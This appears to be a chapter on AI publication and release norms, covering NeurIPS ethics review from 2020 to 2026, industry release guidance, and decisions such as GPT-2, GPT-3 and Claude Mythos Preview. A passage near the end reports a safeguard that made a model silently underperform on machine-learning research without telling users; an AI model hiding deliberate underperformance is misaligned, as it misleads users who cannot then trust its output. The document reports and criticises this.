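NeurIPS got thousands of authors to add something new to their papers little more than three months after announcing it, but OpenAI could not get eight groups to withhold a model. Much of the difference came from what each asked for. NeurIPS asked for a paragraph that did not count toward the page limit and gave rivals no advantage, and it controlled something authors wanted. It could also tolerate some authors not complying, while OpenAI needed every group to comply.

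The compliance rate is weak evidence for a binding norm, because complying took most authors very little effort and most of those surveyed did not think that reviewers were paying attention. The theorists who wrote a statement despite the exemption are better evidence of acceptance. But they too may have written one as a precaution, since hardly anyone knew how reviewers would judge the section and a short paragraph was easy to add.

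In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a question in a checklist. Liu and colleagues found discussions of social impact in only 32.9% of that year's papers, whereas roughly 90% had attempted a statement the year before. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Liu and colleagues searched for set phrases such as "societal impact", the new guidance concentrated on harm, and any discussion in the main text now counted towards the page limit. Still, these differences probably don't explain all of such a large fall, which suggests that many authors had complied in 2020 because they had to.

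About a third of papers discussed impact even though they were not firmly required to. Some authors presumably thought it was right, and others may have wanted a good answer for the checklist. Hecht and colleagues complained in 2018 that computing papers almost never considered negative impacts. A third would be a considerable change, although nobody counted the earlier papers in the same way.

Scientists in other fields have responded to similar demands with as little enthusiasm. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funding agency asked nanoscience researchers to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth".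 The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Most scientists would probably write thin statements if given an unfamiliar task with little help and no reward for doing it well, so thin statements are weak evidence about whether machine learning researchers are worse than others at keeping a norm.

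## How NeurIPS enforced and softened its rules, 2020 to 2026

Whether NeurIPS had created a binding norm depends largely on whether it found and penalized breaches. Authors put little effort into their impact statements, but even an easy rule can bind people if breaking it has serious consequences. Peer review gave NeurIPS the means to both find breaches and penalize them. From 2020 the conference built up a large system for finding ethical problems in papers, but it has reported very few rejections on ethical grounds.

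### From impact statement to checklist

The organisers of the 2020 conference kept their instructions vague on purpose. One of them told Shevlane that they had been lenient because the first year's statements would give later authors precedents to follow. They also gave ethics reviewers no specific guidance on what counted as harm to society, hoping that researchers would work this out over time.

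In March 2021, the new programme chairs, who manage the review of papers, announced a replacement for the 2020 rule in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They had considered an author survey and other comments on the rule. Authors no longer had to write a separate section on broader impact, but one question on the new checklist was whether they had discussed any negative effects on society.

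NeurIPS (2021) said the checklist consolidated the previous year's effort. It still expected authors to discuss potential harm, with examples including disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training huge models. But the discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which had gone up from eight pages to nine, and authors could use the extra page for their results instead.

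The organisers also changed the purpose of ethics review. In 2020 ethics reviewers saw only papers with a good chance of acceptance, so their review was a last check before publication. In 2021 the organisers sent them flagged papers regardless of scientific quality, because they thought any author could learn from the comments. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and says they were meant to prompt reflection. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a teacher marking a student's essay. In 2018, by contrast, Hecht and colleagues had asked reviewers to act as gatekeepers.

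### How a paper goes through ethics review

The procedure has changed in its details since 2020. In 2026 it had six steps:

1. **A reviewer flags the paper.** The form that reviewers use to score a paper also has a question on ethics. They can tick "no or very minor concerns", a clear major concern that needs no expert, or one of eight areas in which they want expert advice, such as privacy, discrimination or human rights. NeurIPS tells them to ask for ethics review only if the concern would justify rejection once confirmed.
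2. **The area chair checks.** This is the researcher who oversees the reviewers of a paper. Area chairs can flag papers themselves and should make sure that nobody has missed a questionable one.
3. **Ethics reviewers join the discussion.** They are volunteers who take up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July.
4. **They comment and the authors reply.** The comments cover risks and possible remedies. Authors see them without the reviewers' names.
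5. **The ordinary reviewers and the area chair weigh the comments.** Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds, however good the science is.
6. **The authors of an accepted paper decide whether to publish the ethics review.**

In 2021 the chairs also accepted some papers on the condition that their authors make specified changes before the final version.

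Everything after the first step depends on reviewers whose expertise is technical, and in 2021 they rarely agreed on what to flag. In 97% of the flagged cases, only one reviewer had flagged the paper. In an experiment NeurIPS ran that year, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they had only three papers in common. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

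The ethics reviewers disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they split in the remaining 26%. Authors trying to follow the rules would have had trouble predicting how reviewers would apply them.

Some of this came from inexperience with a new form. Reviewers flagged papers for presenting results badly, and for plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. The organisers found other problems by searching the submissions for particular words. This worked well for finding papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons, because a paper either uses such a dataset or it doesn't. It was less reliable for surveillance because, as Shevlane points out, much research that contributes to surveillance never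 uses the word.

### What happened to the flagged papers

The rejections at NeurIPS 2020 are the strongest evidence of enforcement. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' figures: of the 13 papers that went to ethics review, NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. In 2021 about twenty times as many papers went to ethics review, but NeurIPS rejected only one on ethical grounds in the main part of the conference.

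| Year | Submissions | Ethics reviewers | Papers flagged | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 22 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 105 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 128 | 474 (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers with advice to reject or set conditions |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 396 | 502 (3.8%) | — |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 377 | 958 (5.5%) | — |
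| 2025 | 21,575 | 641 | — | — |

The 2021 figures cover only the main track, while those for 2022 to 2024 also include a separate track for papers that introduce datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The 2022 count is uncertain because *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 500 flagged papers and the next year's organisers reported 474. The figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from NeurIPS (2023), NeurIPS (2024) and NeurIPS (2025) respectively, none of which gives the number of rejections.

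The 2020 reviewers saw only a small group of papers that someone had already found worrying, so the fall from four rejections to one doesn't prove that the organisers had become more lenient. All eight papers with conditions in 2021 ended up in the conference. The chairs rejected the ninth partly because they decided that the authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. NeurIPS also rejected a paper from the datasets track partly because of ethical concerns. It rejected nearly 7,000 papers that year for academic reasons.

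In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethics concerns, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Some reviewers were flagging papers they already disliked, so the lower rate is not evidence that papers were penalized for bad ethics.

There is some evidence that the ethics reviews educated people. Some authors made significant improvements and told the organisers that the feedback had helped. But authors replied to only 140 of the 452 reviews (31%). Some of those who didn't reply had presumably withdrawn their papers, since 29% of flagged submissions were withdrawn.

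Changes in the flagging rate are even harder to interpret, because the rate depends on the form and on how alert reviewers are, as well as on how seriously researchers take ethics. The 2023 organisers noted a fall from 4.4% to 3.8% and thought that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate reached 5.5% in 2024. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without saying why, and the ethics chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of the 115 main-track papers flagged this way. From 2023 reviewers in that track had to name at least one area of concern, which probably explains part of that year's rise in flags for discrimination and bias, from 47 to 122.

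### A chess paper and GPT-3

A NeurIPS 2021 paper described a way to identify people by how they play chess. It implied that the same method could recognise people from other habits, such as how they write. Someone might use such a method to unmask an anonymous author.

Two ethics reviewers commented, and a programme chair asked the authors to revise the paper. The chair thought that identifying chess players was fairly harmless, but that the authors had said too little about using the method elsewhere. The authors added an ethics section arguing that researchers should study identification in a harmless setting like chess to understand the risks before someone builds a similar tool for a more sensitive one. NeurIPS then accepted the paper.

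Shevlane thinks the new passage was a justification invented after the fact, since the introduction had treated chess as a test case for more general tools. The review changed the paper's discussion of the risk but not its method. That was a reasonable remedy if the main worry was that the authors had overlooked the risk, but an added paragraph would do little to stop others from using the method to expose people.

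The year before, NeurIPS had accepted a much more consequential paper, OpenAI's on GPT-3, and given it a best-paper award. OpenAI had delayed publishing it because it feared the paper would advance AI capabilities more than safety. Both OpenAI and its critics were concerned about bias and misuse.

Rejection would have achieved very little. The paper had been online since May 2020, and OpenAI was already withholding the weights, so the conference could decide only whether to honour the work. NeurIPS was also judging submissions on whether authors had thought enough about the consequences, and by that standard the paper was exemplary because of its unusually long impact statement.

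### Why peer review is a weak lever

Shevlane argues that ethics review was bound to be weak because NeurIPS added it to a system designed for judging papers. He gives four reasons, which apply to some kinds of research more than others.

**Single papers are too small a unit for assessing social effects.** Social scientists study television's effect on politics, not the effect of each of the thousand inventions behind it. Most NeurIPS papers likewise add a small improvement to a set of shared methods. No reviewer in 1986 could have assessed the effects of the standard procedure for training neural networks, which researchers published that year. Its effects became clear only decades later, when computers were fast enough and other techniques were available.

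This argument is convincing for general methods but much less so for datasets. A collection of photographs of people who never consented is a problem whatever anyone later builds with it. In 2022, reviewers flagged about 25% of papers in the datasets track and 3.5% in the main track. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 dataset papers they counted as flagged, and considered 25 of these serious and four severe. Reviewing one paper at a time can work when the harm comes from something the authors made or did.

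**Authors have reason to be bland.** They want their papers accepted, so they avoid anything a reviewer might dispute. An academic told Shevlane that people who worked on general training methods would write that better methods might reduce carbon emissions, because they thought reviewers expected that sort of thing.

In a paper submitted to ICLR 2022, for example, the authors wrote that their work was relevant to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer complained that this lacked nuance and asked for the implications of this particular paper. The authors deleted the passage and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact.

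Most authors seem to have written their statements in a hurry, so fear of reviewers is not the only explanation for bland ones. The GPT-3 paper also shows that candour did not have to hurt a paper, though few authors had a result that strong to protect them. NeurIPS now tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative effects. This could help if fear of reviewers is the main cause and authors believe reviewers will follow the instruction.

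**Rejection is too blunt a way to limit risk.** A safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are, roughly, the best ones, because they do most to advance what AI can do. A conference that acted on this view would have to reject its award-winning papers. Rejecting half of all papers on ethical grounds would cause an outcry, so the organisers need a definition of risk that lets nearly every paper through.

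But NeurIPS can do more than accept or reject a paper. In 2021, ethics reviewers sometimes recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing data and code, and the chairs can require such changes by accepting a paper conditionally. That year's one main-track rejection suggests that time is the main limit on this option.

Another possibility is to delay publication, which physicists tried in 1939. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb, and he and colleagues at Columbia University arranged for the journal *Physical Review* to record when it received papers on nuclear fission but hold off publishing them. The authors could then still claim to have been first. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. A conference that tried the same today would also have to persuade authors not to post preprints.

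**Researchers have little control over how their work is used.** Once a paper is out, its authors don't know who is using it and have no right to stop them. Ethics reviewers can do little more than ask for warnings, which developers are free to ignore. In one case, they worried about a method for reconstructing medical scans, and the chair told the authors to add that nobody should use it on patients without further study by medical professionals.

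The gap is narrower when researchers release a model, because they can set terms for its use. It is narrower still when a company runs the model on its own servers. It is widest for theory and general methods, which make up most of the conference's papers.

These reasons help explain why ethics review drifted from the consequences of research to how researchers carry it out. A 2021 paper used recordings from headbands that measure brain activity to estimate people's mental effort. Although the data were anonymous, the participants had consented and an ethics board had approved the study, the ethics review concentrated on data protection rather than on what employers, for example, might do with such headbands. For another paper, which used brain scans from monkeys, the reviewers asked how the researchers had treated the animals, which is the kind of question a reviewer can get answered within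 a few weeks.

But Shevlane's account gives too little weight to the organisers' own choices. Peer review did not require them to describe ethics review as educational, or to accept a new paragraph as a sufficient remedy. Luccioni and colleagues preferred guidance to penalties as a matter of policy. A stricter committee could have used the same power more often, though it would still have struggled to agree on which papers deserved it.

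### The rules in 2026

The 2026 handbook keeps the checklist compulsory. Authors attach it to the submission and publish it with the final paper, and it does not count towards the page limit. Papers that don't meet the submission requirements risk rejection without consideration of their merits. An incomplete discussion of social impact is less risky, because NeurIPS doesn't require a section on broader impacts and tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

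The invented team that built a program to predict sepsis from hospital records should not normally have its paper rejected just for admitting on the checklist that it has not discussed possible harm to patients. But if the team used the records without permission, a reviewer could flag the paper for a major concern about privacy and consent.

Organisers have tried to help authors complete the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which an AI assistant checked papers against the 2024 version. Authors volunteered 234 papers, equal to about 1.5% of that year's main-track submissions.

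The checklist now sits beside a Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS circulated as a draft in 2022 and adopted in 2023. Its rules vary greatly in strength:

- **Prohibitions.** NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it bars work that facilitates illegal activity.
- **Duties in doing the research.** Authors must pay participants at least the local minimum wage and follow their institution's procedures for research on people. They should not use datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.
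- **Reflection on consequences.** Authors should consider whether others could use their work to injure, deceive, discriminate against or spy on people.
- **Care in publishing.** Models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users have to accept. Authors who find a security flaw in someone else's system should follow the owner's procedure for disclosing it.

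The provisions on publishing are the closest NeurIPS has come to the restraint that OpenAI asked for in 2019. The provision on security flaws is firmer than the one on risky models because it specifies an act and a person to notify. Bengio and colleagues had already listed failures to notify the owners of vulnerable systems among the common problems of 2021. The provision on risky models doesn't define a high risk or specify how much control is enough. Under the code, authors should also supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, which may include the model's weights. The code therefore combines norms of openness and caution but doesn't specify which should prevail when they conflict.

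The handbook says that a violation of the code "may" bring severe penalties, but it does not require them. NeurIPS can investigate a paper even after the conference, revoke its publication, inform the authors' employers and other conferences, and restrict the authors' future participation. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations. In past cases, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

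Ordinary reviewers may have more influence than this suggests. Their scoring guide lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the reasons for the lowest score and reserves the highest score for papers that have none. The handbook also gives failure to discuss dual use (both harmful and beneficial applications) as an example of a clear concern that needs no ethics expert. The reviewer or area chair may ask for a revision or recommend rejection, as with any other flaw. A count of rejections on ethical grounds would not include a paper that lost marks this way, so such counts may understate the risk to authors.

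### Other conferences

By 2022, several other conferences had adopted rules, most of them milder than the compulsory statement NeurIPS had started with. According to Shevlane, ICML expected authors to point out and address the risks of their work. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers. CVPR, the computer vision conference, strongly encouraged authors to discuss ethical and social implications and asked reviewers to give credit for doing it well.

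Language processing conferences have gone furthest in making ethics a routine part of review. In 2021, NAACL, the North American conference, flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (NAACL, 2021). That was about 8%, nearly three times the rate at NeurIPS that year. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that the chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually rejected one of them. Most of the conditions concerned human-subjects research and ethics board approval, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), so these reviewers also concentrated on how the research was done.

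In December 2021, ACL Rolling Review, the review system shared by several of these conferences, combined its ethics and reproducibility checklists into one. *Arr Changes December* (2021) describes the new checklist's purpose as "to inform and educate", much as NeurIPS described its own, but authors had to complete it to present at NAACL 2022. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, was still finding serious cases later. Its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) count 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. In the decisions reported, the committee found no issue with one paper, minor issues with 24 and major issues with 27, and recommended rejecting four.

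Some organisations also began reviewing projects before researchers had written a paper. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Such reviews can change a project while it is still under way, which avoids one weakness of the conference system.

### Retreat or a modest rule made permanent

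These six years can be read as a retreat by NeurIPS. It first asked every author to discuss social consequences. Within a year, after complaints, it let authors answer a question instead, and far fewer papers then discussed the subject. The organisers then repeatedly assured authors that ethics review was not meant to penalise them. Very little enforcement is left compared with what Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018.

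The other reading is that NeurIPS gave up an unpopular experiment and kept a smaller rule that could last. The checklist has survived six conferences under changing organisers. NeurIPS had one ethics reviewer for every 430 submissions in 2020 and one for every 34 in 2025, so ethics review grew much faster than the conference. The organisers also replaced vague instructions with a written code, and other conferences built similar systems. Researchers in the field probably would not have kept volunteering in the hundreds to run ethics review if they had merely tolerated the idea.

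Each reading is right about a different part of the rules. NeurIPS has moved towards clear duties, checkable by reviewers, on consent, pay, withdrawn datasets and the disclosure of security flaws. It now only encourages researchers to address the wider consequences of their work, which it once required, and its reviewers have often accepted better wording as a solution.

The inference about cohesion fails if researchers turned down one norm but adopted a substitute. The checklist and the code do substitute for the impact statement as a way of making authors consider ethics, but they are a poor substitute for a norm of withholding dangerous work. The provision on high-risk models is vague, and the organisers' accounts of ethics review in 2021, 2022 and 2023 describe no paper that they rejected for releasing a model without safeguards.

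## Industry guidance and company decisions on release

NeurIPS could judge a paper, but it mostly left whether to release the model behind it to whoever had trained the model. For the most capable models, that is now nearly always a company. Since 2019 companies have received plenty of advice on release, and several have written their own policies. Advice, a company's policy and a norm can all lead to the same result, such as a model whose weights stay private, so we can tell them apart only when someone doesn't follow them. A company that ignores advice loses nothing. It can discipline employees who break its own policy, but it can also rewrite the policy, and its rivals don't have to follow it. If a norm existed, researchers elsewhere would expect the company to comply and would treat it worse if it didn't.

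### The Partnership on AI's advice

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited AI researchers and company managers to a dinner. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the event in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, complete with paper, code, training data and trained model. One breakthrough, a program that automatically finds flaws in software, posed a decision close to the one Anthropic faced in 2026.

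The guests did not agree on a rule. In a poll of 20 researchers, which the hosts called unscientific, one group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. Shevlane adds that the guests also discussed, but did not settle, whether company laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. One guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check.

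They did agree that if the field restricted openness, everyone should follow the same rules. Conditional followers would want this, since a laboratory that withholds work when others don't gives up credit for little benefit. But people who want a common rule may still disagree about what it should be.

The Partnership on AI listed on its project page ways that uncoordinated restraint could go wrong. A competitor might use one company's delay to launch a similar system without safeguards. A student might rebuild a withheld system from the parts its makers had published. A talented young researcher might choose an employer with no review process, because publishing everything is better for a career. The Partnership also worried that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

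In May 2020 the Partnership held two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which called the field fragmented and wanted a standard approach across many countries. The institute recommended that all conferences require impact statements, that somebody keep a record of papers rejected as too risky, and that reviewers demand more of authors as the risk increased. It also wanted researchers to publish their expected results and social effects before starting a project. That would have addressed a weakness of the NeurIPS statements, which authors wrote after finishing the work.

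The Partnership on AI's main product was the white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which made six recommendations to three audiences.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report a paper's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power used. 2. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. |
| Heads of research organisations | 3. Review possible consequences early in a project. 4. Commend researchers who point out possible harm. |
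| Conferences and journals | 5. Judge in peer review how well authors have dealt with consequences. 6. Set up a separate review of risk, with experts from several disciplines. |

The Partnership's advice was more specific than NeurIPS's 2020 instructions. It recommended that authors discuss only what their own paper makes newly possible, in proportion to how much the paper contributes. Researchers presenting a small improvement could cite someone else's discussion of the shared risks, which would have avoided many near-identical paragraphs about bias. For a paper too risky to publish in full, the Partnership suggested removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

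The Partnership could not impose a policy even on its member companies, so ignoring the recommendations had no consequences. The white paper acknowledged that the field had reached no consensus, and suggested that AI researchers consider an advisory body like the American board that had reviewed the H5N1 influenza papers. That board had advised removing parts of the research but reversed its advice after the authors revised a manuscript, so nobody found out whether the original advice would have prevailed.

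There is little evidence that the white paper changed what anyone did. Conferences adopted rules like its fifth and sixth recommendations, but NeurIPS had introduced ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist about six weeks before the white paper appeared. The organisations that told NeurIPS's ethics chairs about new internal reviews credited the conference's process. In 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* credited the Partnership with making space for discussion, but found that the field still had "no standards body or default convener" on safe release.

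### Joint guidance in 2022 and 2023

A year after the white paper, four Stanford researchers wrote that "the community currently lacks norms on release" for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*). Meta, the research group EleutherAI and a project led by Hugging Face favoured broadly open release. OpenAI sold access to its models but kept the weights private, while Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

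Liang and colleagues did not expect consensus, but they objected to each developer deciding alone, because a single release of a dangerous model could do great harm. They proposed a review board that would consider one request at a time:

1. A developer announces which models outside researchers may apply to study.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal with a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review it, and the board makes a recommendation.
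4. The developer decides, and everyone can see whether it overruled the board.

They hoped that norms would emerge from many such decisions, as case law does from judges' rulings. Unlike those rulings, however, the board's decisions would not have been binding, and it could only have embarrassed a developer that had chosen to take part.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere, another company that sells access to language models, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). It recommended banning misuse and enforcing the ban, documenting a model's weaknesses, and consulting people from varied backgrounds. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added messages of support. The statement is evidence that companies selling access agreed on how to run such a service, but it gave no test for when to withhold a model. None of the open developers on the Stanford list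 was among the named supporters. Liang commended the three companies but wanted more voices from universities and civil society, because "the legitimacy of the process" mattered too.

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) published voluntary guidance on foundation models, after consulting people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. For frontier (the most advanced) models, its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* recommends staged releases and restricted access until the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards. OpenAI tried much the same approach in 2019. A vice-president of Meta supported the guidance, although Meta was releasing models openly.

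Meta gave up very little by supporting *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance divides models into three tiers and reserves the top one for those well beyond the current state of the art. It gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as an example of the middle tier. Its recommendation to restrict access therefore applied mainly to models that nobody had yet released, and companies can more easily agree to restrict future models than to withdraw a current product.

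### Why companies can hold work back

The Partnership advised heads of research to review work before publication, which is easier for a company than for a university. Companies have managers who can stop a paper, and policy staff and lawyers whose job is to consider the risks of publishing it, as Shevlane found in the groups that built models like GPT-2. A doctoral student told Shevlane that a company can tell a researcher earning $200,000 a year that following its norms is "the least you can do". Nobody can say that to all university researchers, who work at many institutions in many countries.

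Policy staff also give companies a way to coordinate without involving the rest of the field. OpenAI's policy team was in contact with similar teams elsewhere, including Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Companies sometimes withheld work for reasons unrelated to GPT-2. In July 2019 Facebook decided not to publish the code for Pluribus, a program that plays poker better than the best humans, reportedly because people could use it to cheat online.

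A dispute at Google in 2020 showed how the same power could suppress research on risk. Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its AI ethics researchers, to hold off publishing a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected the company of suppressing criticism of a technology it was developing. Gebru left the company. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. The paper still came out in 2021.

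Companies can use internal review to block a dangerous model or a paper warning about one, and outsiders have trouble telling which they have done. The Partnership noted in its white paper that companies rarely publish details of their reviews, and suggested that authors might have to report any changes their employer had made to a paper. This would help readers judge edited papers, but they would still not know about blocked ones. Researchers who had followed the Gebru dispute had some reason to distrust a norm that relied on companies' internal reviews.

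### From GPT-2 to paid access

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped aiming to eventually publish the model's weights. The model had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 without announcing it on its blog. An employee told Shevlane that the company had deliberately released "a really big, dull paper" because it did not want to draw attention to how fast AI was advancing.

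The next month OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to the model on OpenAI's servers and gets a reply, but the customer never holds the weights. OpenAI could therefore vet the developers who built products on GPT-3, monitor what they did with it and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Another employee described the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". It dealt with two problems of staged release, because OpenAI could respond to misuse after release and could give more researchers access without having to trust them with a copy of the model.

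OpenAI also had commercial reasons. The API began around January 2020 as a tool for its own researchers, and staff soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and the employee who described the dull paper acknowledged "a slight incentive to try and make some money". OpenAI had published the paper quietly, but after early users of the API posted demonstrations online in July, GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems yet.

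Companies often had both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse of the company's API often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI could learn this because it ran the model itself. The company also reported that basic safety research made its systems more useful commercially.

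A developer that withholds weights only to keep a capability out of circulation has much less reason to continue once other groups have published comparable models. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 within weeks of the first public equivalents. But it did not publish GPT-3 when Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a capable language model, in 2023. By then OpenAI was selling access to its models, and publishing weights would have helped its competitors. Safety may still have played a part, since a company can monitor how its model is used only if it keeps the weights private. Even so, private weights are weak evidence of a norm of restraint, because a company with no interest in safety would probably keep them private too.

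### How people received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a decision much like OpenAI's on GPT-2. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give the model to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, instead of releasing it publicly. It wanted to give the people who defend important software a head start. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published such an account of a model it was not selling.

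Several objections from 2019 returned. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described the strategy as "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that some of the same people, including Jack Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced GPT-2. In another essay, he argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could, at least in a simplified test.

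Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that language models had been finding flaws for years and that Mythos was only solid, incremental progress. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, so it failed about half as often. These results don't establish how dangerous Mythos was, because an attacker needs only one serious, unfixed flaw.

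Other commentators were more sympathetic. The developer Simon Willison, who had also written about the GPT-2 decision, said in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting Claude Mythos "sounds necessary to me". The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry had been dismissive in 2019, but this time the evidence was real.

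Anthropic also had a better answer to EFF's objection that OpenAI could not warn anyone able to fix the problem. It could identify the defenders, give them the model and expect each flaw to become less dangerous as they repaired it. The friendlier reactions may therefore reflect computer security's old norm of responsible disclosure more than a new norm in machine learning. They also came from a few prominent writers, and no survey shows what most researchers thought.

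Researchers were angrier about the public release in June. One of Anthropic's new safeguards made the model perform worse on some machine learning research without the user's knowledge. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard so that the model would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and tell the user which it had done.

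Anthropic kept the limit but stopped keeping it secret. This is a good example of criticism working as a penalty, because it quickly made a company change its product. The critics enforced a duty to be honest with researchers, which is closer to the norm of openness than to restraint. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. This was a kind of staged release, but the stages depended on who the user was rather than on the size of the model.

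### Models that companies have not released

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Because OpenAI gave up a planned product, the decision is better evidence of restraint than its refusal to publish weights. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

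Some employees think their companies should go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the disagreement exists than of how many people are on each side.

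OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The critics of GPT-2 had argued about what other people would do with the model. By 2026, unreleased models had themselves caused serious security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face. A publication norm would not prevent such incidents, even if every company followed it.

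A company can also profit from keeping a model internal. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their most capable models in-house and sell outsiders products that use the models' abilities for business, science and mathematics. Other researchers would then have even less access than they had to GPT-2, and would again have to take the company's word for how dangerous the models are.

Many developers have never accepted that they should withhold weights. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), names Meta, Mistral, Stability AI, Hugging Face, Together AI and EleutherAI among those that frequently release models openly. HAI also cites a British regulator's finding that open release was the most common approach for publicly disclosed models as of August 2023. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies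 and are some months behind the best closed ones.

### Whether the companies share a norm

The leading American companies have converged on keeping the weights of their strongest models private, and two of them have restricted or cancelled a release because of risk. This convergence has some of the five features of a binding norm, each only in part.

The companies do not agree on what the norm would require. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what people could do with it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Both are good reasons, but a company that recognised only one of them would have released one of these models. There is no common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release, or for what a developer must do before releasing it.

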